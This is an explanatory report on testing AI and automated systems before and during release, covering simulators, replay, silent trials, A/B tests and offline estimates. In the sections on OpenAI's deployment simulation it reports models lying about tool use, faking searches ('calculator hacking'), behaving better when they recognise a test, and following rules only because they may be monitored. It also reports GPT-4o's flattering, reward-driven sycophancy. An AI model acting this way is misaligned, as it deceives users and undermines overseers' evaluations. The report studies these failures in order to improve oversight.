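Disagreement can also help a team decide when a cheap simulator is good enough. A costly simulator produces detailed sensor data and models the physics of the car, while a cheap one may give the driving system the exact positions of other road users and use simplified equations of motion. *Multi-fidelity testing* combines the two. In *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026), it works like this:

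1. The researchers run a sample of scenarios in both simulators and record whether the results agree.
2. They train a classifier to predict agreement from a scenario's settings, such as the car's speed and its distance from a pedestrian.
3. A search program then generates increasingly dangerous scenarios. If the classifier's estimated probability of agreement is above 0.8, the scenario runs in the cheap simulator. Otherwise it runs in the costly one.
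4. The researchers repeat any failure from the cheap simulator in the costly one to confirm it.

In the first step, the two simulators gave matching results in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other. Nearly all of the matches were harmless scenarios, and the simulators showed the same failure in only 1.7% of cases. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that the simulator that needs less compute can find failures.

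In equal time, SimFusion found an average of 156 confirmed failures per search, compared with 74 when every scenario ran in the slower simulator. It also needed 31% fewer runs of the slower simulator. The researchers credit the classifier that chooses the simulator, but it found only 17% to 22% more failures than choosing at random, so most of the gain seems to come from using two simulators.

The method is better suited to finding faults than to showing that there are none. The researchers took a sample of scenarios that the car had passed in the simulator that uses less compute and reran them in the one that uses more. The car failed 20% of the reruns in an emergency-braking test and 16% in a motorway test.

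Published research gives little guidance on which parts of a simulator most need to be accurate. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 76% of the studies they surveyed tried to reduce the reality gap, for example by generating more realistic images or adding real hardware. But only 61 of the 235 used measures from more than one of four groups: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety. A study that measures only how realistic its images look can't show that better images make test results more accurate. The survey covers only peer-reviewed papers, and car companies may know more.

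### The UN rules on automated driving

Regulators have to decide how much simulated evidence to accept despite these gaps. In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which grew out of earlier guidelines. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2024), an entry on a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists a proposal to turn the guidelines into provisions for judging whether a manufacturer's virtual tests are credible.

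The rules combine several kinds of evidence rather than relying on a single test. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists virtual, track and real-world tests. Simulation can cover thousands of dangerous situations, track tests can repeat some of them with a real car, and road tests add situations that nobody planned. Manufacturers must also have a safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and controlling risks. Alvarez's *UN adopts world's first global safety rules for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that these systems need independent audits. After release, manufacturers must monitor their cars and report on safety.

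The manufacturer combines this evidence in a safety case, the kind of structured argument that Ashmore and colleagues had in mind. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft takes this approach instead of setting a single performance threshold. A car therefore can't qualify just by completing a set number of simulated kilometres, but much depends on the judgement of whoever assesses the argument.

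The forum voted twice on identical rules because the rules fall under two international agreements. One version is UN Regulation 185, under a 1958 agreement. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries in this agreement will accept automated vehicles from one another without further checks. The United States, Canada and China do not belong to it. The other version is a Global Technical Regulation, which takes effect in a country through that country's own laws.

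Sources differ on when the rules take effect. In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date about a month away. But the secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles told AFP, in a report carried by CTV News, that he expected January 2027. If he is right, the rules the forum adopted are not yet in force as of early December 2026.

The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but called them a beginning, not a "definitive validation of this technology". According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain and the European Commission have proposed using Regulation 185 as a basis for accepting virtual tests as an alternative to physical ones in vehicle rules outside automated driving.

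### Simulated customers

Developers of language-model products can simulate users instead of roads. The insurer could have a language model play a customer with a rejected dental claim while its own agent tries to help. This test is a closed loop, like a driving simulator, because the simulated customer's next message depends on the agent's last reply.

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank uses simulated customers to test the agent that handles customers' questions about their cards in Brazil. The simulator, Snowglobe, creates customers with different goals and ways of writing. When the agent tries to look up a delivery or order a new card, Snowglobe intercepts the request and returns an invented result. These results have to be consistent, so an address must stay the same each time the agent looks it up, unless something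 has happened to change it. Two of the researchers work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe.

To check the simulator, the researchers compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones for each of four versions of an earlier agent that Nubank had used with customers. An LLM judge graded both sets on five points, such as whether the agent had failed to reissue a card correctly. The versions' failure scores in simulation and in real use had a correlation of 0.74.

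The researchers also compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which counts the pairs of versions that both rankings put in the same order. Four versions make six pairs, and the rankings agreed on five of them:

τ = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67

Both rankings had the same version first and the same version last. A simpler simulator, made by prompting language models directly, ranked the best version last. However, with only four versions, a simulator that ranked them at random would do at least as well as Snowglobe one time in six.

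The simulated customers were also easy to tell from real ones in some ways. For example, real customers wrote 50 words or fewer in 89% of conversations, while simulated customers did so in 22%. Failure scores sometimes differed too. The worst version scored 0.56 in simulation and 0.44 in real use. Nubank therefore uses the simulator to reject clearly worse candidates and live experiments to judge small differences.

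The bank next used simulation to develop a new agent that could handle more kinds of requests. In simulation, the fifth version transferred customers to a human unnecessarily in 16.0% of conversations, down from 22.4% for the first. In a live A/B test against the old agent, the new one raised customer satisfaction by 36.69 points. This score is the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would advise against it. The share of sessions in which customers finished without asking for a person rose by 4.90 percentage points.

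The team then set out to replace the new agent's language model. It tried 29 configurations in over 16,000 simulated conversations, far more than it could reasonably have tested on customers, and chose Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model with downloadable weights. In simulation, this model completed more conversations than the existing one but failed 35.2% of checks on retrieving the status of a request, compared with 2.4% for the existing model. The team revised the prompt to reduce these failures before going live. In a second A/B test, the self-service rate rose by 8.82 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

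These live results show that the new versions were better, but not how much simulation contributed. The agent in the first test could do more than its predecessor, which may explain much of the gain in satisfaction. Nubank also had no comparison team that developed an agent without the simulator. Candidates rejected in simulation never reached customers, so nobody knows whether one of them would have done better.

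The clearest benefit was speed. The team averaged 4.4 days per version with simulation, compared with 21.2 days for the earlier agent. Even this comparison is between two different projects, and the developers had presumably learned from the first.

The simulator stood in for the bank's own systems whenever a request would have changed anything in them, so the simulations did not test those systems. If the agent correctly ordered one card but the bank's system would have sent two, the simulated conversation would still count as a success. The simulations did reveal some technical faults, including a server missing the software to read the agent's requests.

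## What can real inputs show before users see a new model?

Nubank's simulated customers usually wrote longer messages than its real ones. A team whose product is already in use can avoid this mismatch by testing a new model on real customers' inputs. The insurer can replay last month's claims through the new model. It can also run the model on today's claims while hiding the model's decisions from clerks and customers, which is called shadow running. It can also reweight customers' recorded responses to the old system to estimate how a new one would have done.

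### Replay and shadow running

Replay is fast and needs few labels. If the candidate and the incumbent agree on 9,700 of 10,000 claims, any difference in their accuracy comes from the other 300, so clerks need to check only those to find out which model is more accurate.

However, stored claims may differ from what a live model would have received. Suppose hospitals often correct a diagnosis code a week after sending the claim. The archive holds the corrected code, but the live model has to decide with the original. *DEPLOYR*, which describes a system for running models inside hospital records, reports a similar problem. When 12 models that make laboratory predictions ran on live patients, without affecting care, their AUCs were generally several points lower than on stored data, probably in part because some of the archived data was not available at the moment of prediction.

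Shadow running exposes such gaps because the candidate gets its inputs through the live system. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes how engineers at the ride-hailing company first replay historical data, then shadow-run the candidate and compare its outputs with the live model's, before giving it a small share of traffic. By 2025, shadow running covered more than 75% of Uber's critical live uses. The company doesn't report how many faulty models it stopped this way, so this figure doesn't measure how much shadow running helped.

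Agents are harder to test in shadow mode. If the insurer's new agent could issue payments during the test, some customers would be paid twice. Developers therefore have to block or simulate every action that changes something outside the conversation.

### A silent trial of a kidney model

Doctors call shadow running a *silent trial*. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model uses ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys to predict which infants will need an operation. Its AUC on held-out images was 0.90.

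From August to December 2020, the researchers ran the model silently on 523 kidneys from new patients. The AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing, and the model flagged every kidney as needing surgery.

The team first suspected that differences in the patients explained the poor results. The new patients were younger than those in the training data, averaging 35 weeks old instead of 61, and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right. But giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The researchers then noticed that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When they saved the new images as JPEGs before passing them to the model, the AUC rose to 0.85.

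They retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where it reached 0.91. This is better evidence than the 0.85, because the team had tried several repairs on the first trial's data before finding one that worked. The model still flagged 46% of the kidneys that didn't need surgery.

The held-out test could not have revealed the file problem because its images came from the same JPEG collection as the training data. Replaying that collection would not have revealed it either.

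Silent trials can also reveal failures that have nothing to do with the model's predictions but leave even an accurate model of little use. In *STEP*, Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026) present software for running such trials in pathology, where models examine images of tissue. They point out that the system may overlook eligible patients, fail to find a slide, or return a result after doctors needed it.

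Another advantage is that the predictions can't influence the labels, as the alerts from the second Epic sepsis model may have done. Few hospitals make full use of this. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues, 2026) found 75 silent trials published from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUC, but far fewer described checking the outputs against clinicians' findings about the patient.

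### Reweighting old decisions

Sometimes a team wants to know how people would respond to a new system's choices. Suppose the insurer's app shows each customer with a refused claim either a written guide to appeals or a video, and records whether the customer then phones for help. The log contains each customer's response to the format the app showed, but not to the other one.

If the old system chose partly at random and recorded its probabilities, the insurer can correct for the difference between the two systems. Let *x*<sub>i</sub> be what the system knew about customer *i*, *a*<sub>i</sub> what it showed, and *r*<sub>i</sub> the result, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Let π<sub>old</sub> and π<sub>new</sub> be the probabilities with which the two systems make that choice. The *inverse-propensity* estimate of the new system's success rate is

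V̂ = (1/n) · Σ<sub>i</sub> r<sub>i</sub> · π<sub>new</sub>(a<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>) / π<sub>old</sub>(a<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>)

Here are three customers, for an old system that showed the guide 80% of the time and a new one that would show it 40% of the time:

| Shown | Old probability | New probability | Weight | Result | Weight × result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
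| Guide | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Video | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The estimate is 3.5/3, or 117%, which is impossible for a success rate. If the third customer had phoned, the estimate would have been 17%. With so few rows, the estimate depends mostly on one heavily weighted customer.

The method is still right on average. The old system showed the video to 20% of customers, and a weight of 3 makes them count as 60%, the share who would see it under the new system. The 80% who were shown the guide get a weight of 0.5, so they count as 40%.

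The variance depends on how far the two systems differ. Suppose half of all customers succeed whichever item they see. The insurer then needs three times as many customers to reach a given precision as it would if it tried the new system directly. If the old system had shown the video only 1% of the time, each video customer would have a weight of 60, and the insurer would need about 71 times as many. If the old system had never shown the video, no amount of data would help. *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (2026) proposes keeping the variance low by choosing the probabilities before collecting the data.

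The method works well when there are few options and the old choices were fully random. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) tested a version of it on Yahoo's front page. For ten days, the page showed some visitors an article chosen at random from about 20, producing about 40 million records. The researchers kept only the records in which the system under test would have picked the same article, and calculated the system's click rate from those. This discards about 19 in 20 records, but the results were very close to the live click rates on each day.

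Evaluation is much harder when a system chooses several items at once. A shop that displays five products in order from a list of 100 has about nine billion possible displays, so the old system will hardly ever have shown the one the new system prefers. Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018), in *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, faced this problem at Criteo, an advertising company. A common remedy is to cap the weights, say at 100, which lowers the variance. But the cap reduces the influence of choices that the new system makes much more often than the old one, and any improvement probably comes from those choices. In one case, the researchers needed a cap below 100 to keep the variance acceptable, but above 10<sup>23</sup> to guarantee a small enough bias.

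They compared several versions of the method with the results of 39 live A/B tests. Simple capping had a correlation of −0.15 with the live results and missed 64% of the real improvements. Scaling the capped estimate back up helped, but a single scaling factor can still reverse a result. For example, suppose registered customers are 10% of the total and bring in 10 each under the old system and 12 under the new one, while the others bring in 1 under both. The average rises from 1.9 to 2.1. If the cap removes 30% of the registered customers' weight and none of the others', the scaled estimate is

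(0.1 × 0.7 × 12 + 0.9 × 1) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 1.8

and the better system appears worse. Correcting each customer's estimate separately avoids this. That version had a correlation of 0.49 and missed 16% of the improvements. Even so, a correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the live results.

Reweighting is close to useless for free text, because an old model will almost never have written the same text as a new one. Developers of language models can instead run the recorded inputs through the new model and grade its outputs.

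### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used replay to forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave. Their method has five steps:

1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
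2. The candidate writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix a grading prompt for each, and use the share of bad replies as the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

They applied this to about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts and conversations with attached files. A language model graded the replies for 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as producing hateful content, inventing facts and lying about tool use.

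The alternative was a set of deliberately hard prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. It covered nine of the 20 categories. The real rates in those nine changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next in 13 cases. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the hard prompts did so in seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of such changes.

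Three of the five cases that only replay got right concerned extremist content. The models gave no unsafe answers to the hard prompts on that subject, so those prompts could not show any change. In real use, the rate of unsafe replies rose from 0.1 per 100,000 in one release to 2.0 in the next. Replaying hundreds of thousands of ordinary conversations can measure rates that low, which a few hundred hard prompts can't.

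The forecasts also helped compare categories. Across 60 combinations of category and release, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, the forecast rate of lying about tools was 198 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 207. The previous model's rate was 65, less than a third of that.

### Where the forecasts failed

Before looking at how GPT-5.4 had behaved in use, the researchers registered a test of whether their forecasts were better than assuming that each rate would stay the same. If a category occurs *K* times in *N* replies and the forecast rate is *p*, the score is

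−[ K · ln p + (N − K) · ln(1 − p) ] / N

A lower score means the actual count was less surprising under the forecast. Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but worse on average (p = 0.66), so the test did not support the claim that replay beats the simple guess.

Much of the forecast error came from two categories. For invented facts, replay predicted a rate of 127 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 322 and the previous model's was 268. The second category was *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for information. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a much better estimate.

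Replay did better when behaviour had changed. It came closer to the actual rate than the simple guess did in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. But a team can't know before release which categories will change.

The evidence that replay beats hard prompts is also weaker than the 92% suggests. On the registered score for GPT-5.4, replay beat hard prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected an error in the analysis after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat this result as confirmation. They had also revised the forecasts after the model's release, though before anyone on the team saw the outcomes. With the original forecasts, filed before release, replay's advantage over hard prompts was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

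The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has had only one real test. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that their audit would have revealed it before that release. But calculator hacking was fairly common, and a replay of one million conversations would probably not show a failure that happens once in ten million.

### Tools and changed inputs

A forecast can be wrong because the replay environment differs from the real one, or because people use the new model differently. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own real conversations. Let *F* be the forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations, *S* the rate when GPT-5.4 replays its own, and *A* the actual rate. Then

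F/A = (F/S) · (S/A)

*F* and *S* come from the same model in the same environment, so F/S measures the effect of changed inputs. *S* and *A* come from the same model and the same kind of conversation, so S/A measures the effect of the environment. If one effect halves the estimate and the other doubles it, they cancel out and the forecast will be right by accident.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference, which they have since fixed, between their software for generating replies and the software behind ChatGPT.

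Tools are a more lasting problem. An agent may read files, search a database and send requests, and the results depend on the state of the outside world at that moment. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the team wants to predict.

The researchers therefore had a second language model imitate the tools, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the imitator the original session, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A third model then saw a real and a simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the imitator lacked the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when the imitator had all of it, which is about what guessing would give. This is encouraging, but a simulation can look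 real to a language model and still produce the wrong rate of misbehaviour.

Outside auditors have no access to a company's private conversations. To test how well they could forecast with public data, Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Forecasts this accurate can provide a rough warning but are not good enough for a close comparison.

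### When a model recognises a test

Language models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves in use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 replies when it takes a prompt for a test, and in 10 of every 1,000 otherwise. If it recognises 99% of test prompts and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, it will misbehave about 1.1 times per 1,000 replies in the test and about 9.6 times per 1,000 in use. Adding more test prompts of the same kind would not reduce this error.

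Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was close to the rate for real ones. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people doing homework or trying out the model.

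A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for signs that it had. They found statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether a model follows its developers' intentions) in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from two groups of such tests, but in 0.018% of real conversations.

Williams and colleagues also looked for a broader behaviour, *metagaming*, which OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario given to the model. A model that follows a rule only because a monitor might detect a violation is metagaming, even if its reasoning doesn't address whether it is being tested. It may stop following the rule when it concludes that it is unmonitored. They found metagaming in 62% to 76% of the alignment-test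 samples and 0.12% of real conversations.

On all three measures, rates in replay were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, so replay removes most of the clues that reveal a test. Replay can't show how a model would behave if it learned to hide its reasoning, because two of the three measures rely on what the model writes down.

### How users respond

None of these methods shows how people respond to the new model's outputs. If the insurer replays old complaints through a new model, it can grade the new replies, but each customer's next message answered the old model. Williams and colleagues replayed only one reply per conversation for most of their forecasts. They also tried simulating several turns, but this did not noticeably improve the estimates, and a simulated user can't establish what a real one would have done. Reweighting uses real responses, but only to what the old system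 showed.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, tested a system that searches doctors' notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. They measured it with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and missed cases. The system scored 0.92 on 263 stored notes and 0.72 to 0.79 in a three-month silent trial on 884 new ones, although the trial scores also cover judgements of severity, cause and certainty.

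Neither result could show whether the system would help the staff who review such notes, since they might accept its mistakes or spend longer checking its work. The researchers therefore had 17 staff review notes with and without it, in random order. With it, the median time per note fell from 428 to 242 seconds, and the staff agreed with one another much more often. They also got notes completely right somewhat more often, which suggests that they didn't agree more simply because they had all copied the same mistakes.

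## What do live experiments add, and when can offline results replace them?

Gallifant and colleagues learned how their system affected staff only by having staff use it. A company whose product is already in use can do the same on a larger scale by giving the candidate system to some of its users. The company learns how people respond, but those users get a worse product if the candidate is bad.

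### Canary releases

A canary release limits that harm. The insurer might run one like this:

1. Send 1% of new claims to the candidate and the rest to the incumbent.
2. Compare crashes, response times and approval rates for the two versions over the same hours.
3. If any of these passes a limit that the team chose beforehand, send all claims back to the incumbent.
4. Otherwise, raise the candidate's share to 5%, then 25%, and finally 100%.

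Small canaries miss rare faults. If a fault strikes each request with probability *p*, the chance that it spares all of *n* requests is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For a fault that strikes one request in 10,000 and a canary of 10,000 requests, this is

(1 − 0.0001)<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 0.37

If a fault affects one request in 10,000, a team that tests the candidate on 10,000 requests has a 37% chance of missing it. If the team then releases the candidate to a service with a million requests a day, the fault will occur about 100 times a day. Reducing the chance of missing it to 5% takes about 30,000 test requests.

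These figures assume that the team would recognise a single case of the fault, as it might with a crash. But if the existing system already fails on 10 requests in 10,000 for other reasons, the new fault raises the expected number of failures to 11, and chance alone often moves such a count by three or more.

The canary group may also differ from everyone else. If the insurer starts with one region, a change in approvals may come from that region's hospitals rather than the candidate.

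### What randomisation establishes

An A/B test avoids this problem by letting chance decide who gets which version. Let Y(new) be a customer's result with the candidate and Y(old) the result with the incumbent. The insurer wants to know the average effect,

E[ Y(new) − Y(old) ]

Nobody can observe the same customer's results under both versions. But if a coin toss decides which version each customer gets, the two groups will be alike on average in age, health and everything else, including things the insurer never recorded. Both groups also live through the same flu season. Any difference in their results that is too large to be due to chance must come from the version they received.

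*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft compares live versions of a model that suggests code as programmers type. The team picks a small random fraction of users of its VS Code editor and divides them equally between the versions. Most tests last at least a week, because people work differently on different days.

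An A/B test measures the effect of everything that differs between the groups. In one of the Copilot tests, both groups had the same model, but for one group the editor stopped bringing back suggestions the user had ignored. That change alone cut the number of suggestions people dismissed by 22.4%. A team that changed the model and the editor together could not tell which change had helped.

Randomisation can also fail without anyone noticing. Suppose the insurer assigns 100,000 customers by coin toss and finds 50,600 in the old group and 49,400 in the new one. Chance would produce a split this uneven only about once in 7,000 tests, so something has probably removed people from the new group. If the candidate crashes before it can record some customers, the ones who remain will make it look better than it is. Testers call such an unexpected split a *sample ratio mismatch*, and Gong and colleagues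 checked for it in every experiment they report.

The groups can affect each other too. If the candidate refers more claims to clerks who serve both groups, both groups will wait longer. Their waiting times will then look similar, even though the candidate caused the delay. *A Bias Correction Approach for Interference in Ranking* examined this kind of interference on a travel website and found that ordinary estimates could be off by as much as 15% for clicks and 29% for bookings.

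### How many users does a test need?

Suppose a website turns 5% of its visitors into customers and wants to detect a 1% relative improvement, from 5% to 5.05%. Let *p* be the current rate and *d* the difference to detect. The usual formula for the number of users in each group is

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · p(1 − p) / d²

The 1.96 gives a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Here *p* is 0.05 and *d* is 0.0005, so each group needs about 3 million users.

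| Relative improvement | New rate | Users in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.5% | 30,000 |
| 1% | 5.05% | 3 million |
| 0.2% | 5.01% | 75 million |

The smallest of these improvements is a realistic target for a mature product. *Transforming Location Retrieval at Airbnb* (2024) describes even a 0.2% gain in bookings as very significant and hard to achieve by improving search. Few companies have enough users to measure such a gain. Rare faults are also hard to find by comparing rates. According to the formula, detecting a rise from 10 failures in 10,000 requests to 11 takes about 1.6 million requests on each version.

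A team can often reduce the number of users a test needs by leaving out those whom the change doesn't affect. Booking.com compares models on the cases where they disagree, according to *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), a summary of a paper by the company's data scientists. Suppose a candidate changes what 10% of visitors see and raises the conversion rate among them by 10%. The overall gain is only 1%, so a test on everyone needs 3 million users in each group. A test on only the affected visitors needs 30,000 in each group, and the site will find each 30,000 among 300,000 visitors. However, the site has to run both models for every visitor to know where they disagree.

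### Bandits

A test that splits users evenly between two versions keeps sending half of them to the worse one until the test ends. A multi-armed bandit moves users to the better version as evidence comes in.

Suppose version A converts 5% of visitors and version B 6%, and 100,000 visitors arrive. An even split sends 50,000 of them to A, which loses 500 sales compared with using B throughout. A simple bandit might split the first 20,000 evenly and then send 90% of the rest to whichever version is ahead. If that is B, as it almost certainly will be, only 18,000 visitors see A and the loss is 180 sales. But the company collects less data on A, so the margin of error on the difference in conversion rates grows from about 0.28 to 0.36 percentage points.

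Changing the split during a test can also create a difference that isn't there. Suppose two identical versions both convert 4% of visitors on weekdays and 8% at weekends. By luck, B is slightly ahead on Friday, so the bandit gives it most of the weekend traffic:

| | Weekday visitors | Weekend visitors | Sales | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 5,000 | 1,000 | 280 | 4.7% |
| Version B | 5,000 | 9,000 | 920 | 6.6% |

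Version B looks far better only because more of its visitors came at the weekend. The team can avoid this mistake by comparing the versions within each period and then averaging the differences. Bandits suit short-lived choices such as headlines, where picking a good option quickly matters more than knowing exactly how much better it is.

### Peeking, many metrics and short tests

*Recommender Systems* (2023), a primer, reports that teams commonly run an A/B test until they find a statistically significant difference or run out of time. This greatly increases the number of false winners. If two versions are identical, a single check at the end has a 5% chance of finding a significant difference. A team that checks ten times, at equal intervals, and stops at the first significant result has about a 19% chance. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the team can check only once, at a sample size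 fixed beforehand, or require stronger evidence at each check. With ten checks, that means a p-value below about 0.011 each time.

Stopping a test early is easier to defend when the candidate seems harmful, because a false alarm makes the company reject a good candidate but doesn't expose users to a bad one. Gong and colleagues ended four of their 24 tests early, mostly because interim results showed that the candidate was clearly worse.

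Looking at many metrics raises the chance of a false positive, as peeking does. The Copilot team reports 12 metrics for each experiment. If they were independent and the candidate changed nothing, there would be a 46% chance that at least one appeared significant at the 5% level. The final version appeared to reduce dismissed suggestions by 10.06%, with a p-value of 0.045. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by 12 and requires a p-value below 0.0042, so this reduction doesn't count as significant, although an 11% cut in the time to display a suggestion does.

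The team still needs several metrics, because a candidate can improve one while making another worse. A model that makes more suggestions may get more of them accepted but also interrupt people more often. Gong and colleagues therefore choose a target metric for each experiment and treat other measures as *guardrails*, which must not get significantly worse. They also hold back a candidate when the margin of error is too wide to rule out real harm.

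Guardrail metrics can't detect effects that appear after a test ends. If the insurer's new refusal letters discourage people from phoning, a two-week test will show fewer calls, but complaints to the regulator may arrive three months later.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy release

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the matter. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what its tests had found before the release:

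| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, but none of the release checks tracked sycophancy |
| Expert testers | Staff who spend time talking with each new model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy |
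| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | The users seemed to like it |

The numbers looked good but the testers were uneasy, so OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

The way OpenAI trained the update probably made the A/B result less informative. The company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test then used the same kind of ratings, and a model that had learned to win approval would be expected to do well on them whether or not its answers were good for people. Testing more users would have measured approval more precisely without revealing this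 problem.

OpenAI also admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and didn't fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, according to a forum post that reproduces part of the first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Flattery may please someone at first but do harm over many conversations.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to expert testers, and let some volunteers try certain models early. It also promised to block a release over behaviour problems, such as deception or personality, even when the A/B test results look good.

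The Copilot team had a similar experience with a more mundane fault. Its model sometimes wrote the right code in the wrong place, for example putting a password field before the email field instead of after it. Staff noticed this while using the model themselves, but neither the offline benchmarks nor the A/B tests had picked it up. The team then wrote 19 test cases, including failures of this kind, and now runs them first on every candidate. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* assigns known failures to offline tests and new ones to live use. But in both cases here, people noticed something new by trying the model by hand, and the live metrics could not register it.

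### Do offline gains predict live ones?

Live tests are slow and need many users, so teams want to know when a better offline score is enough. Booking.com could check this early because it routinely tested its models in randomised experiments. *Learning to Match* (Mavridis, Estevez and Bernardi, 2018) puts the number of such models in the hundreds. The following year, the same three data scientists compared offline gains with business results for 23 pairs of old and new models. Data Science Central's *Surprise* reports a correlation of −0.1 between the improvement in offline score and the change in conversion rate.

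With only 23 comparisons, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.3. That leaves room for a weak positive relation but not for a strong one. The data scientists suggested several reasons:

- A model may already have produced nearly all the business value it can.
- As models improve, old and new ones disagree about fewer users, so there are fewer people whose behaviour could change.
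- The offline score may measure the wrong thing. One model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a user was viewing. People clicked to compare them, but the abundance of choice hurt bookings.
- Predictions that are too accurate can unsettle customers.

Speed also matters, and offline scores usually don't measure it. When Booking.com deliberately slowed its service by about 30%, it lost about 0.5% of conversions, more than many model improvements gain.

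These results come from classifiers and ranking models built before 2019, but the Copilot team had little more success in 2026. It compared 20 candidates' scores on five offline benchmarks with their A/B results and found no statistically significant correlation after correcting for the number of comparisons. Scores on one benchmark rose with the number of suggestions that users accepted, but in the first phase of the project they correlated even more strongly with the number dismissed (a rank correlation of 0.84), so the benchmark may mostly have rewarded models for making more suggestions.

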